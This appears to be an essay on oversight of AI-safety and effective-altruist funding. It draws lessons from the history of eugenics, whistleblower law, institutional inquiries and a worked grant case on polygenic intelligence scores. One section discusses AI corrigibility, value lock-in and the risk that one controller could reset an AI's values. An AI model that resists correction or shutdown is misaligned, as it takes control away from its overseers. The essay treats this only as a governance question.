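The Carnegie Institution kept funding the Eugenics Record Office for years after its own reviewers had condemned it. With several funders, critics can find support more easily, but so can bad projects.

If each funder has an even chance of rejecting a worthwhile but unpopular project, a single funder will reject half of such projects, while four funders who decide independently will all reject the same one only about 6 per cent of the time. But if each funder has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful project by mistake, at least one of the four will approve it 34 per cent of the time. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Independent funding therefore suits criticism and basic research better than work that could do serious damage. Funders ought to warn one another about such work.

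Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders would clearly help but be hard to achieve. To meet Cremer's target of halving their reliance on effective altruist donors, organisations would have to persuade outsiders that their work is good. But for many AI safety groups, the richest outsiders are AI companies, which have their own reasons to prefer some findings.

The Human Genome Project shows what a fixed budget for scrutiny can achieve. In 1988 its first director, James Watson, promised 3 per cent of its money for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and the share later rose to 5 per cent. This funding supported a generation of scholars and helped lead to a 2008 law that bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genes, though the law does not cover life or disability insurance. The scholars could publish objections but could not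 halt the sequencing, and their grants came from the project they were studying.

The programme also did not change Watson's own views. In 2007 he told a newspaper that he was gloomy about Africa's prospects, claiming that tests showed Africans were less intelligent. Soon afterwards he retired as chancellor of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which stands on the site where Davenport had worked. The laboratory took away his honorary titles in 2019 after he said his views had not changed.

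Five per cent of the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has spent on AI since January 2024 is about $10 million. That could pay for several independent teams, but someone other than Coefficient would have to choose them.

Effective Ventures commissioned one outside investigation, in which the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud at FTX. Wise and colleagues also wanted a full inquiry into the movement's links with FTX but knew of nobody conducting one, and Robinson said in 2024 that Effective Ventures had no plans for further investigations. Regular reviews would be more useful than one after a scandal, if the reviewers published their findings and the organisation had to reply by a fixed date. The Carnegie Institution's reviewers could not make it reply.

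### Critics with protection and pay

The law now protects some critics inside AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

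Neither law covers forums, conferences or grantmaking charities, so a company's safety researcher who reports a catastrophic danger has legal protection, but an independent researcher who criticizes a donor's strategy does not. Employment law often protects charity staff who report crimes, but the scholars who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper were worried about future grants, which nobody has a legal right to. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan but would not normally ask whether a whole field shares a mistaken assumption.

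Britain's Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed, and later reported that the charity had strengthened its finance and legal teams. But charity regulators look mainly at money and management, so they are unlikely to object to a charity's ideas about intelligence.

Whistleblowers can also help when nobody has broken the law. The effective altruists' experiment with scoring people partly by IQ became public because someone leaked a document about it to Cremer. The person behind the experiment told her that the measure had been dropped and agreed that the community should know about it, but she says nobody told the community.

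Cremer's draft also proposed a "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy. Independent people would run it, and its minimum budget would rise with the movement's spending. The danger is that a foundation created to find faults will report some even when the work is sound. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for specific checks, such as repeating an experiment or recalculating a forecast, and agreeing to publish the results whatever they are.

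Critics need somebody in power who has to respond to them. There is little evidence that paying critics changes decisions. Effective altruists held a competition for critical essays and left 253 comments on Cremer and Kemp's paper, but Cremer says they changed nothing that mattered. Congress likewise passed the immigration quotas in 1924 despite criticism from Gilman and Jennings.

Criticism is also hard on the people who receive it. Robinson found it difficult to recruit leaders for Effective Ventures, partly because the forum magnified public attacks on them and they often couldn't reply for reasons of confidentiality. One of Cremer and Kemp's readers argued that funders should not have to keep paying people who consistently make bad arguments. That is reasonable, but a funder may not be the best judge of an argument against its own beliefs, so outsiders should make that decision.

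### Keeping research apart from campaigning

Bateson refused to join the eugenicists because he thought campaigning would damage genetics. Davenport both ran eugenics research and promoted eugenic policies, so he had little reason to look for evidence that he was wrong. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend studying what could kill everyone separately from the question of which futures are worth having. For example, a biologist can estimate how far an engineered virus would spread without deciding whether people should settle other planets.

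Cremer and Kemp use this distinction to criticise the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on its values. They reply that people need some values before they can say what counts as safe. A peaceful world that gave up industry would look like a disaster to a transhumanist, but others might be content to live there. The separation is easiest to make for extinction, because almost everyone can agree in advance that extinction is bad.

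Some AI safety work already follows this model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence for governments but does not recommend policies. American tax law also pushes charities to move heavy lobbying into separate organisations, although these can share donors and staff with the charity.

When Britain's Genetical Society kept out of politics in 1934, its members said nothing about the Nazis' false claims. A better rule would let researchers speak freely but stop campaigners from deciding which results researchers publish. A group that sponsors a bill could still pay for research on the danger the bill addresses, if the contract let the researchers publish whatever they found.

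### Guests, names and apologies

In 2018 about 100 students at University College London (UCL) protested outside the provost's office. According to Pi Media's *UCL issues formal apology for past involvement in eugenics movement*, they had learned that the psychologist James Thompson had organised annual conferences there that promoted research on supposed links between genes, race and intelligence. UCL's rules required organisers to tell the university about their speakers. UCL said the conference organisers had not done so, and nobody noticed the breach for several years.

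The provost set up an inquiry that December into UCL's history of eugenics. Its recommendations, listed in Pi Media's *Long-awaited UCL Eugenics Inquiry results released*, included teaching all students about that history, recruiting and keeping more disabled staff, and checking how accessible the university was. But Cain writes in *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry* that ten of the inquiry's 16 members, including himself, would not support the report, and that the chair never put it to a vote. The dissenters, known as the MORE Group, published separate recommendations. The official report stopped at the 1930s and did not investigate the conferences, although they were one reason for the inquiry.

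UCL apologised in January 2021 and removed Galton's and Pearson's names from its buildings, lecture rooms and prizes, according to its statistics department's newsletter, Sample Space (2021). UCL also paid for scholarships on racism and a two-year research post, according to Research Professional News' *Division among UCL eugenics inquiry as official report condemned for failing university*. These steps mostly changed what UCL teaches and whom it honours. If the inquiry had examined the conferences, it might have done more to show how the university should deal with the next one.

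Learned societies have also reviewed their own histories. In 2023 the American Society of Human Genetics, whose first president was Hermann Muller, published a review of its history and apologised for its early leaders' part in eugenics and its own silence about later injustices. Britain's Genetics Society hired outside authors, which made its history more credible. Aylward and colleagues say the society approached them in 2021, after critics accused its journal of defending Ronald Fisher's eugenics. But neither society licenses geneticists, so neither can stop a company from selling genetic scores for embryos.

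Rules about living people are harder to make. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks argues that scientists should exclude racist and sexist colleagues on moral grounds, even those who answer their critics carefully. In Hicks's view, claims of inborn racial differences give violent movements recruiting material. Hicks also rejects the complaint that research on such differences is taboo, noting that mainstream journals have regularly published it.

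It is hard to decide whom the rule should cover. Hicks defines hereditarianism as the attempt to explain racial disparities by biology and "thereby justify" them. Someone could propose a genetic explanation, rightly or wrongly, without thinking it justifies treating anyone worse. A rule built on Hicks's definition would exclude them along with the propagandists, and if the explanation were true, that person's colleagues would take longer to find out.

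Organisers could instead publish a sentence explaining why they invited each special guest, disclose any payment and any well-known controversy, and admit anyone else who behaved decently. Under this rule, Manifest could still have invited Richard Hanania to discuss prediction markets, but it would have had to state that reason publicly. The rule would have done little for people who did not want to share a room with him. Grantmakers could similarly check recipients before making an offer, which the Future of Life Institute failed to do with the Swedish foundation.

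### Decisions that can be undone

Doctors could not reverse Carrie Buck's sterilisation when her diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Longtermists worry about a similarly irreversible mistake on a larger scale, in which the builders of a very powerful AI system permanently fix their own values in it. MacAskill calls this "value lock-in". If Julian Huxley had designed such a system in 1930, with advice from leading biologists, it would probably have recommended sterilising people with intellectual disabilities, and it might still be doing so today.

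AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed literature up to late 2023 and put corrigibility in a group of papers on undesirable behaviour, the smallest of their eight groups. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall one that other people have downloaded.

A correctable system also obeys whoever can correct it. If only one company or government can change the system's values, it could use that power to impose new ones. Major changes should therefore need the agreement of several bodies with different interests, though urgent faults would then take longer to fix.

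An expiry date on a law is a weak protection, but it forces legislators to vote if they want to keep the law. Cremer and Kemp use the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, as an example of emergency powers that spread. Congress put time limits on some of the Act's surveillance powers, then renewed them for years before letting three of them lapse in 2020. Sweden's sterilisation laws stayed in force unless parliament repealed them, so it could ignore the ombudsman's criticism in 1947. Useful protections can lapse too, so legislators should put time limits only on powers over people and make people's rights permanent.

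### A request to fund intelligence enhancement

Suppose an AI safety funder receives a request for $2 million over three years. The applicants want to build a better polygenic score for intelligence and publish it for free. They argue that parents will use it to have cleverer children, who may later make advanced AI safe.

The funder should begin with the reason for the grant. If the score were ready in 2030, the first children chosen with it would turn 25 in about 2056. The same money could fund a safety researcher at $200,000 a year for ten years, starting now. The applicants might reply that the score would also help parents who want healthier children. That is a different project, and the funder should ask for a separate application rather than let the benefits of one project make up for a weak case for the other.

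Some conditions should apply whatever the benefits. The applicants must not pay or press anyone to choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence. They should also show that the volunteers whose DNA they plan to use agreed to this kind of research, since many people give samples to help prevent disease. Any employee of the funder who has invested in an embryo-testing company should take no part in the decision.

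The funder should then send the proposal to a geneticist and a statistician who do not depend on it for money. These reviewers should check whether the score predicts differences between siblings, and how well it works for people without European ancestors. A paid panel should include patients who have been through IVF and people with intellectual disabilities accompanied by supporters they have chosen. The panel should be able to publish its objections, and the funder should have to answer them. The panel should not have a veto, because its members may disagree with one another and cannot speak for every disabled person.

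Deciding whether to publish the score is the most difficult part. Once it is online, nobody can withdraw it, and a government could use it in ways the applicants never intended. If the applicants kept it secret, outsiders could not check it, and only people who could afford a private company's test would benefit. The funder could pay for the testing and delay any decision about release until the reviewers and the panel had seen the results.

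Given the case the applicants make, the funder should probably say no. The benefit for AI safety is distant and uncertain, and the funder would be tempted to steer parents towards favouring intelligence, which Benson-Tilsen's own rules forbid. Refusing would leave the field to private investors, who may be less careful, but they are already paying for such scores, so another $2 million would not give the funder much influence over them.

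A funder could offer about $200,000 for an independent test of the intelligence scores that companies already sell. Investors have less reason to support such a test, and parents now have to rely on the companies' own figures. Supporters and opponents of enhancement could both use the results, and the funder should promise to publish them even if the scores work better than critics expect.
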